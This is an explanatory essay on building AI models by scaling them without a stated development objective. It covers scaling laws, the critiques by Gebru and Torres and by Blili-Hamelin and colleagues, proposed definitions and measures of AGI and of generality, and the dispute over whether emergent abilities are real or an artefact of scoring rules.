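# Scaling AI models without a stated objective: the criticism, the defence and the proposed alternatives

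## What does it mean to scale a model without a stated objective?

Scale-first development is the practice of training a larger AI model and finding out afterwards what it can do. Since about 2020 it has been the usual way of building language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the large set of numbers it uses to make these predictions. Scaling a model means giving it more parameters and more text to learn from. Both require more compute, the amount of calculation used in training, which developers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

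Critics complain that developers use the compute before saying what the model is for, so no test could show that it had failed. Defenders reply that people discovered these models' most useful abilities by scaling, and that nobody could have specified those abilities in advance. The two sides disagree partly over the word "objective", which has three meanings here, and the criticism is plainly false under one of them.

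### Three things called an objective

The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve. For a language model, it is mainly the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Every model has a training objective, since without one there would be no way to tell which changes to the parameters were improvements. The claim that developers train large models with no objective is therefore false if taken literally.

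Most large laboratories also state a broad aim, often artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though people disagree about what would count. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has a looser aim, and it is hard to think of a test result that would show it had failed. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it promises more scaling to "further explore the frontier of model intelligence".

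The criticism concerns the development objective, which is the developer's statement of what the system is for, specific enough that a test could show the system has failed. A hypothetical example is a model that makes fewer errors than hospital pharmacists on the same two thousand questions about drug doses. Such an objective is more specific than AGI and closer to how the system will be used than next-token prediction.

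DeepSeek's developers did state some aims of this kind for their model. They wanted to serve long-running agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) more cheaply, in particular by shrinking the cache in which the model stores intermediate results for a long input. They report that the main part of this cache takes about a quarter of the space that the previous model needed, a figure that anyone with the model can check. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* contains no comparable target for what the model should be able to do. The developers ran the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and described the resulting "distinctive capability profile". The model was strong in mathematics and competitive programming, level with the best closed models on standard agent tasks, and weaker on tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. DeepSeek may have had private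 targets for all of these abilities. A published report is poor evidence of a team's unpublished aims, and the same caution applies to most claims about what laboratories did or did not intend.

### The common task method

The older practice of starting from a test grew out of embarrassment over failed promises. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts how promises on that scale ended in disappointment and funding cuts. DARPA, the American defence agency that paid for much of the work, had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress, and in the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the idea to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA,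 and to work on speech recognition and machine translation.

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the method as having four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, in which a program must identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The program's score is the share of unseen images it gets right. The best methods now reach about 99.87 per cent, and researchers regard the problem as solved. They can say so because the problem and the measure of success were set before anyone trained a model.

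Research in language processing did not always have the discipline of a stated objective. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports interviews with researchers about how the field had changed, and the older ones remembered "patient money", DARPA grants that required no deliverables. Many interviewees dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, a decade after DARPA's first benchmark programmes. The discipline that critics miss therefore lasted two or three decades, depending on whose dating one accepts.

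Language models began within the common task method. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that next-word prediction is itself a common task, in which researchers split a body of text in two, train a model on one part and report its error on the other. The Transformer, the network design behind practically all of today's language models, was also first proposed for a specific task, machine translation, in 2017. But models trained to predict internet text turned out to summarise, translate and answer questions as well, and from then on people wanted them for those abilities rather than for their scores on next-word prediction.

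Kearns sees the new term "foundation model" as an important step away from the common task method. The term names a general-purpose model, built for many uses that nobody lists in advance. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) likewise treats language models as adaptable foundations for whatever scenario a tester picks. Many of the tests for these models came from the earlier period. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a large number of benchmarks were designed for models that had first trained on the benchmark's own examples and chose from a closed list of answers. Researchers now put the same questions to open-ended models, and it is unclear how far the scores still mean what they used to. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now base claims about general capabilities on benchmark scores, since benchmarks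 were introduced to replace grand claims about general intelligence with narrow, checkable ones.

### What a scaling law predicts

Developers can still predict one score well before a large run, and it is the score on the original task. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Their measure of prediction error was the loss. To compute it, take the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, take the negative of its natural logarithm, and average over a test text. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain and right every time. For a developer who divides compute between model size and data in the best way, they fitted this formula:

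*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) A formula like this, which relates prediction error to model size, data or compute, is called a scaling law.

Multiplying the compute by ten reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, to 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, of its previous value. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for a run of one petaflop/s-day and 2.37 for a run of ten. At those losses, the smaller model gives the correct token a probability of about 7 per cent (a geometric mean), and the larger one about 9.4 per cent. A hundred times the compute lowers the loss by 21 per cent, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the compute. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, and Kaplan and colleagues found that the relation held over eight orders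 of magnitude.

These historical numbers are specific to one dataset and one way of splitting text into tokens, and later researchers also changed the formula. The law fitted in *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for recording experiments on model designs, includes a term for irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) treats the fixed exponent as a simplification, because at any finite budget the effective exponent drifts as models and datasets grow. These changes leave the basic practice intact, since developers refit the curve.

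A fall of 11 per cent in the loss does not show which abilities a model has gained. The loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most of those tokens are ordinary words and punctuation. If one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 1 per cent to 90 per cent, that large improvement in arithmetic lowers the average loss by only 0.0045. The tenfold increase in compute lowered it by 0.29, so a developer who knew the new model's loss to two decimal places could not tell from that figure whether the model had learned to add.

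Kaplan and colleagues saw this. They left it as an open question whether a lower loss brings improvement on the language tasks people care about, and warned that the smooth curve "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Their comparison was with economic growth: from the aggregate figure nobody could work out which technologies had produced it. (Whether abilities really appear abruptly as models grow, the question of so-called emergent abilities, is a separate dispute.)

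### From compute budget to release

Developers of large models today start with a budget or a size. The Ling 2.0 models are an unusually frank example. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) says the series was conceived "with the long-term goal of training trillion-parameter foundation models", which gives a parameter count where one might expect a purpose.

The next step is a set of small training runs. *ArchSpace* uses five compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and, in one of its settings, tries four to six model sizes at each. Researchers fit a scaling law to the results and use it to choose the final model's size and number of training tokens. The Ling developers extrapolate in this way over more than a hundredfold increase in compute, and they test new ideas at 1 per cent of the cost of full training. This stage has a real target, because the scaling law predicts a loss for the final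 run and that run can miss it.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict text or other data. DeepSeek trained the larger model of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers mix web pages with code and mathematics and often save the harder material for late in the run. Someone who adds code to the mixture presumably wants a model that programs better, but the standard measure at this stage is still how well the model predicts the next token, and there is no set level of programming ability it must reach.

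After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and adjust it to people's preferences. Then, or as part of the same stage, they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can provide the score. In the simplest scheme that van Duijn and colleagues describe, a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. It rewarded each according to what *DeepSeek-V4* calls "specific success criteria", then taught a single model to imitate all the experts. Somebody had to decide what counted as success before this training could start, so "training a larger model and seeing what happens" is an unfair description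 of this stage, and the criticism fits pretraining much better.

This concession may matter more as models grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for models of 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent for models of 680 million. Those models are tiny by current standards, and the percentages may not carry over to large ones. If the share does keep growing with model size, more of the compute will go to tasks that somebody chose.

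Still, a reward is a training objective. It specifies how to score one attempt at one task, but not how good the finished model has to be at the work people will give it. A developer could therefore write many reward functions without having a development objective.

Developers evaluate the model after the pipeline has run, when, as van Duijn and colleagues put it, "we wish to find out how well the model performs". Most of the benchmarks already exist by then, and developers surely keep them in mind throughout. But the published record usually lacks an evaluation target, meaning a result on a named test, fixed before training, by which to judge the trained model. DeepSeek's account is typical in comparing results with those of rivals. *DeepSeek-V4* puts its strongest model slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro on reasoning tasks, and estimates that it trails the leading models by three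 to six months. This comparison ranks the model but can't show whether it passed or failed, because nobody had said publicly how well it should perform. The developer then releases the model, commonly with a technical report that omits the recipe for the training data.

### Two criticisms that people run together

Critics who say that scaling has no goal often also say that it is about to stop working. Romero (2022) made both claims in a newsletter essay, *Ultra-Large AI Models Are Over*. He argued that in the space race, the United States and the Soviet Union had to design new paths towards a clear goal, whereas AI companies racing to build larger models had "blindly followed a predefined path" without knowing why, or whether it led anywhere. In the subtitle, he wrote that the end of "scale is all you need" was near.

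These claims need different evidence. Loss curves and test scores can show whether scaling still works. Kaplan and colleagues expected their trend to level off, since no model can remove the unpredictability of language. They calculated that their formulas must break down at or before about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. Developers kept scaling, using revised formulas. DeepSeek's largest model of 2026 has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, so Romero's headline has proved a poor forecast of size. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, training the model took about ten times the compute at which the 2020 formulas were due to fail.

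That does not affect his remark about the missing goal, which has to be judged by what developers committed themselves to before training. Neither rising scores nor a plateau would settle it, because a method can work very well without anyone having said what it was for, and a project with an exact specification can also stall. From here on, the claim at issue is that scaling works but lacks direction.

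## Why do critics say that general-purpose models lack a testable target?

The best-known version of the complaint about missing direction is *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 article in *First Monday* by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They argue in the abstract that engineers can use standard principles to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which it is possible to develop safety protocols.

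### The argument from engineering

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. To show that a system is safe and fit for use, engineers test whether it performs its intended function under standard operating conditions.
2. A system meant for any task in any setting has no particular intended function and no standard operating conditions.
3. So engineers cannot show in the ordinary way that such a system is safe or fit for use.
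4. Nobody should build a system that engineers cannot show to be safe in the ordinary way.
5. So researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead.

"Standard operating conditions" is a familiar idea in electronics. Gebru told The Markup that an earlier paper, *Datasheets for Datasets*, was based on her experience as a circuit designer. The datasheet of a hypothetical capacitor might specify 100 microfarads, give or take 10 per cent, at up to 25 volts and between −40 and 85 °C. A tester then knows what to measure, and a buyer knows that the specification does not cover use inside an oven. It is hard to see what the datasheet would contain for something advertised as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", a phrase that Gebru and Torres criticise.

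The recommendation to build for defined tasks depends on step 4, which is a judgement about acceptable risk. Someone could accept all the claims about testing and still think that the benefits justify the risk, or that some other kind of evidence would be enough.

Gebru and Torres also extend the argument from AGI, which is hypothetical, to the models that developers sell now. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary with the same title as the original, quotes them as saying that the pursuit of AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". The conclusion does not follow. If nobody can define a system's uses, nobody can show that it is safe, but it may still be safe. The argument supports the weaker claim that nobody knows whether the system is safe, which may be bad enough for a hospital or a regulator.

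(The article also traces the goal of AGI to Anglo-American eugenics through the seven ideologies that make up the acronym in its title, a history to which Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that it treats people with quite different beliefs as followers of one creed.)

### A tumour detector and a chatbot

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain in more detail what goes wrong with testing when there is no task. They are concerned that lawmakers spent a decade designing audits and impact assessments for systems that did one thing, such as scoring loan applications, and now apply them to chatbots.

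A hypothetical program marks possible tumours on breast X-rays. Its developers test it on 10,000 images kept out of the training data, all from women for whom biopsies or later check-ups have settled whether they had cancer. If 60 of the women had cancer and the program flags 54 of them, it finds 90 per cent of the cancers. If it also flags 497 of the 9,940 women without cancer, its false alarm rate is 5 per cent. A hospital could have set acceptable figures for both rates in a contract before anyone trained the program.

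Wang and colleagues identify three properties of an evaluation like this. It is targeted, because it measures the program against the objective its developers trained it for. It is well scoped, because it covers the program's intended uses, which clearly exclude reading an X-ray of a knee. It is reproducible, because another team using the same images and measures should get the same result.

Suppose that people ask a chatbot about tumours. One patient pastes in a pathology report and asks how worried to be. Another describes a lump and asks whether it can wait until after a holiday. A student wants to know how tumours acquire a blood supply, and a novelist wants a scene on a cancer ward. Next-token prediction provides no standard for judging any of these answers. Evaluators therefore test general capabilities, often with multiple-choice questions, and might give the model a medical exam.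 A high mark is some evidence that the model knows medicine, but it does not establish that the model will tell the patient with the lump to see a doctor this week. Wang and colleagues call the link between capability scores and performance on particular real tasks "often quite tenuous".

The chatbot also lacks a clear scope, since no list of inputs defines the limits of its job. The setting matters too, because the same answer about the lump may do no harm if a nurse reads it first but a great deal if nobody does. Wang and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for evaluating a system apart from the people and institutions around it, and they think the trap is largely unavoidable when a general-purpose model is evaluated on its own.

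The critics' case is weaker on reproducibility. Anyone with access to the same version of a model can repeat the same questions and report how much the answers vary. Wang and colleagues argue that prompts and fine-tuning change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, so a result for one version is weak evidence about another. That looks like a further problem of scope, because a test can be repeatable and still cover too few of the forms in which people will use the model.

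Much of a modern model's training does involve chosen tasks, including in the reinforcement-learning stage. Wang and colleagues consider this but maintain their criticism, because later training customises a model that people can still use for a very wide range of other things. For example, a reward for correct proofs supplies a target for proofs but not for the model as a whole.

### Generality debt

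A developer could decide what the chatbot should do with medical questions, ask doctors to write a marking scheme, and test the model against it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that pursuing generality makes it easy to put such decisions off. They use the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone important engineering, scientific or social decisions. The term is modelled on "technical debt", programmers' name for shortcuts in code that take more work to repair later.

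If a developer releases a chatbot without deciding whether it should work out drug doses for children, that decision is left to others. A company that builds a pharmacy assistant on the model may have to make it, or a parent may make it by typing in a child's weight and asking for a dose. Programmers who take on technical debt often deal with the consequences themselves. Wang and colleagues' account of the AI supply chain suggests that generality debt is different, because one firm builds the model, another adapts it and a third puts it into a product, and the first may not know what the third is doing.

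Some of the postponed decisions are hard to see because the word "general" has several meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight that machine-learning researchers have used, including success on a variety of tasks, success on data unlike the training data, the ability to handle several kinds of input, and performance that people find surprising. A model that begins to accept photographs as well as text has become more general in one of these senses, even if it does no more jobs well than before. A developer who promises "a more general model" has not said which of these improvements would fulfil the promise.

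They connect this with what they call underspecification, in which vague goals lead to claims that nobody can refute and tests that do not measure what they should. In one of their examples, a group took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". Nobody had said what a model without imagination would do, so it is hard to see which result could have counted against the claim. A related worry is that a goal as vague as AGI makes it easy to present exploratory research, which looks for patterns without a fixed hypothesis, as confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated beforehand.

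Generality debt is one of six "traps" in the paper, and underspecification belongs to another, called "supercharging bad science". The other four concern how goals are chosen. The illusion of consensus arises when people use one term for different goals. Researchers presume value-neutrality when they treat a political or ethical choice as purely technical. In the goal lottery, luck or money determines the goal, and normalised exclusion leaves affected communities and other disciplines without a say in it.

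Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue by example and citation in this position paper. They do not measure whether groups that aim at AGI do worse science than other groups, and they say that the problems also exist elsewhere and that talk of AGI makes them worse. Generality debt seems the most useful of the six ideas here because it doesn't depend on AGI. Any general-purpose model lets its developer leave decisions for later. But firms also borrow for good reasons. If a developer will know much more about a model's uses after building it, some decisions may be better made late, and calling the delay a debt does not show that it does more harm than good.

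### Can a definition of AGI supply the target?

One reply to Gebru and Torres is to define the system they call undefined, as some researchers have done. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics about AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating what they criticise as more uniform than it is.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems in levels, based on how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The Go-playing program AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso, while the chatbots of about 2024 reached only the level below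 Competent.

The definition gives exact percentiles but doesn't specify what counts as "most tasks". A tester would need to know which tasks to include and how finely to divide them. Splitting office work into fifty tasks while counting nursing as one could move a system up or down a level. Morris and colleagues do require that the tasks have real-world value, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The survey also cites Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who argue that "narrow" and "general" are too coarse and that breadth should have five levels, but testing against those levels would still require a list of tasks.

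A target can also be easy to test but still inadequate. According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check whether that target had been met, but the result would not show what the systems do.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real test. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The paper divides intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each weighted at 10 per cent. A system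 that solves all the tasks scores 100 per cent and counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

Both models failed this test, so the claim that AGI can't have a testable definition is false. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this kind of definition highly for its tradition of test construction and its clear standard of comparison. It finds one important ambiguity, which is whether a system passes if it shows an ability only when someone prompts it.

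Even a passing score would not show whether a model suits a particular use. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level cognition rather than economically valuable know-how, and they do not offer the score as a direct predictor of automation. A hospital, for example, could not judge from a score of 57 per cent how well a model handles pathology reports.

Critics also doubt that the score measures the ten abilities at all. In December 2025, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who directs research at the institute Gebru founded, devoted an episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, to the definition. Much of the episode is mockery, but they also raise a serious objection about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed these tests for people, and Bender says that anyone who wants to use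 them on something else has to establish their validity again for that purpose. For example, if people who can repeat a string of digits backwards also tend to be good at following long instructions, psychologists may treat the digit test as a sign of a wider ability. But that correlation is among people, and a language model might repeat the digits perfectly and still follow long instructions badly.

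Intelligence tests are disputed even for people. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan rejects the idea that IQ tests measure one general ability and describes them as snapshots of current cultural values and conditions.

Google DeepMind researchers have since produced a more cautious framework. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also use ten faculties, but they want private test questions, independent checks and a comparison group of adults with at least a secondary education. They would report a profile across the ten faculties, so that a high score on one cannot hide a low score on another. They list construct validity among the sources of uncertainty and say that existing benchmarks are not good enough, with large gaps for attention, learning and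 social cognition. They also say that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system in the workflow where it will be used. For deployment, then, these researchers grant most of what the critics ask. The remaining disagreement is about whether such a profile is a sensible target for research.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject the view that better definitions could rescue AGI as a goal. They accept that Morris and colleagues reduce confusion about what people mean by AGI, and they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps they identify. But they give three reasons for dropping the goal. First, people want AGI as a goal because it offers the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype even when carefully defined. Third, if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to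 support and benefit human beings.

The first reason has some force against AGI as the only goal, but none against a laboratory that adopts Hendrycks and colleagues' test as one goal among several. The point about hype concerns the effects of a word, which a developer could drop while building the same models. The proposed alternative, "benefiting human beings", is a problem for the paper's own case because it is far less specific than a battery of ten abilities, and it is hard to name a result that would show a model had failed at it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that there are established ways of checking whether a technology meets the needs of patients or consumers, but those methods require first specifying which patients and which need.

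### Can testers measure generality itself?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, accept much of the criticism of intelligence tests. In their comparisons, models that scored higher on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, were not reliably the ones people preferred on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. They conclude that evaluators should stop looking for intelligence and measure breadth directly, as average performance over a distribution of tasks. For a finite list of tasks, the definition amounts to this:

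*G* = Σ *q*(*t*) × *f*(*t*)

Here *f*(*t*) is the model's score on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *q*(*t*) is the share of all tasks of that kind. The formula does not require a theory of the mind, and a developer could set a target value of *G* before training.

The difficulty lies in *q*. Suppose model A scores 0.9 on programming and 0.5 on medical questions, while model B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If four tasks in five are programming, A's generality is 0.82 and B's is 0.64. If only one in five is programming, A falls to 0.58 and B rises to 0.76. Which model is more general depends on what people will use them for. Dhar and colleagues ask only for "a diverse and representative sample of tasks at evaluation time", with no permanent list, but the sample still has to represent some particular mix of tasks. A developer who writes down the expected uses and their shares before training, and sets a score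 to reach, has stated a development objective of the kind the critics want. Shares taken from records of use after release are informative but come too late to serve as a target for that model.

An average can also hide the failures that matter for safety. A model could have a *G* of 0.99 and get every question about drug interactions wrong, if those questions made up 1 per cent of the total. Dhar and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, noting that two models with the same average may behave very differently if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore also plot success against difficulty and define a second measure, the reciprocal of the curve's spread, which is higher when a model's successes sit close together on the scale of difficulty. Used alone, this measure can score a weaker model higher. By their formula, a model that solves everything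 up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond scores about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11. The measure describes the shape of a model's abilities, but someone still has to decide how much ability is enough and on which tasks.

### Laptops and steel

The remaining reply is that engineers have always made general-purpose things. Companies sell laptops even though a laptop can run any program. A regulator checking whether software for planning radiotherapy is safe examines that software for that use, and does not ask the laptop's maker to foresee that use. Wang and colleagues make a similar comparison when they discuss liability, noting that the law doesn't hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people arrange by telephone. They mainly recommend that regulators generally target applications and their consequences instead of the technical features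 of models.

The laptop comparison is a good reply to the claim that a system without a single purpose is untestable. It is a weaker defence of how developers now test models, because a laptop has a specification. Its processor should carry out each instruction in a published list, and engineers can check that it does. A program runs correctly because someone wrote instructions that add up to the intended behaviour. The corresponding low-level specification for a language model is to predict the next token well, and a model can do that without giving a safe answer to someone who asks about a lump.

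Steel may be a better comparison. A steelmaker doesn't need to know whether a beam will end up in a bridge or a barn. It tests the steel for properties such as strength, and the bridge's engineers use those figures to calculate what load the structure will bear. Capability benchmarks are meant to work the same way, with the developer measuring reasoning or medical knowledge and the hospital using the scores to predict how the model will perform there. Engineers can make their calculation because mechanics relates the strength of a sample to the behaviour of a bridge, but no comparable theory relates a benchmark score to what a chatbot will do on a ward, so the hospital has to test the finished product more or less from scratch.

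A court may also struggle to separate the model from the product. Wang and colleagues describe an American legal rule under which the supplier of a component is liable only if the component is defective, integration makes it defective, or the supplier takes a substantial part in the integration. The rule depends on the component remaining distinguishable inside the larger product. Fine-tuning alters the model itself, so a court may find it hard to tell which firm's work caused a bad answer. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that model developers should escape responsibility, since they keep control of the core of the system and everyone downstream depends on them.

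Testing use by use therefore answers the critics' argument when a hospital or a software company turns the model into a product with a stated job. It relies on their premise that a test needs a function and a setting, but leaves open whether anyone must specify these before the base model exists. It does much less to answer the critics when a developer offers a chatbot directly to the public. The general-purpose system is then itself the product, and only the developer is in a position to say which uses it is fit for.

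## Do new abilities appear unpredictably as models grow?

A developer would have to know what a model will be able to do to say before training which uses it will suit, and a scaling law predicts only the model's average error. In 2022 two groups of researchers argued that nobody could predict a large model's abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. The models they studied are now obsolete, but the debate still centres on their claims.

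### Smooth error and sudden arithmetic

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared the smooth curves for loss with published results on particular tasks. On three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The 13-billion version got 8 per cent and the 175-billion version got 80 per cent. Gopher, a family of models from DeepMind, showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent. Their third example, a program-writing model from Google, improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size. When Google then roughly doubled its size,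 from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent.

Ganguli and colleagues thought these jumps were consistent with the smooth loss, because the loss averages over so much text that a change on one task barely affects it. They compared predicting performance on one task to forecasting the weather for one day, which is harder than forecasting it for a whole season.

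Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded from this that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. That conclusion does not follow, because an ability that is absent at one size and present at the next could still be predictable from a measured trend. Most of the later dispute is about whether such trends exist.

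"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collects tasks from earlier results on which scores stay near the level of guessing until training compute passes some amount, then rise well above it. Eight of its examples, from five families of models, used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model gets no further training. GPT-3's scores rose at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute for three-digit addition and subtraction, and at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for four or five digits.

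The Word in Context test, one of the eight, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network design or the training objective might be to blame. They proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google then trained PaLM, which kept the old kind of design but used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it beat chance, so the change of design turned out not to be necessary.

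The sizes in this catalogue are poor guides to future models, though, because smaller models later showed the same abilities. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the 137-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 performed near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance. Training on written instructions at first helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more. Other researchers soon got the same effect in an 11-billion-parameter model, and OpenAI used human feedback to produce a 1.3-billion-parameter model that people preferred to much larger ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and training methods may explain such cases, and they say that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed.

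### Ten correct tokens

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation, which is that the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and a test gives credit only if all *L* tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

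For an answer of ten tokens, four models of increasing size might perform like this:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Someone who saw only the middle column might say that the first model cannot do the task and the last one can. The outer columns show steady improvement with no special moment. (Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula gives the shape of the curve and not exact values.)

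A small test makes the effect worse. With 100 questions, the first model in the table has about a 55 per cent chance of getting none right, in which case the tester would record the ability as absent even though the model does occasionally succeed. Gaps between model sizes can also make steady improvement look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four GPT-3 models, none of them between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

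They tested the explanation by having these models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted the tokens that would have to change to correct each answer, the sharp curves became smooth. When they kept the strict scoring rule but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

For BIG-Bench they had to rely mostly on published scores. To find sudden jumps they used an existing measure:

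emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring sizes)

The emergence score is negative if performance falls as models grow. Five models with results of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 80 have an emergence score of 78, while five whose results rise from 2 to 80 in equal steps have a score of 4. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed signs of emergence. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92 per cent appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

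The second of these rules involves no long answers, so the ten-token calculation does not apply to it, but it also hides gradual progress. A model that raises the probability of the right option from 5 to 30 per cent still scores zero if a wrong option has 35. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA on tasks of this kind with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no question, that score is the square of the gap between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the right answer.

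Schaeffer and colleagues also made an ability appear to emerge in small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs. These networks improve smoothly with size, but if a tester counts only the images whose error falls below a chosen cutoff, the ability seems to appear suddenly. This proves that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the published ones. The researchers claim only that some of those appear to be mirages, and they don't rule out emergent abilities in large language models. They could not query several of the models with the best-known jumps, including PaLM and Gopher, because those models were private.

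An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported the result under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", a stronger claim than the paper's. Finding a smoother score for some arithmetic and multiple-choice tasks after the fact does not show that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable.

Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that scoring by exact match could hide a series of small improvements. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was falling even in models whose scores had not improved. But they could not use the loss curves to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

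### The user's score

A company that wants a model to copy ten-token account numbers from invoices can't use a number with one wrong token, so the middle column of the table is the one that matters to it. As accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the share of account numbers the model gets right rises from one in nine to three in five, and the company may well describe that as a new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues have explained why the rise is steep, but it is still steep on the measure this company needs.

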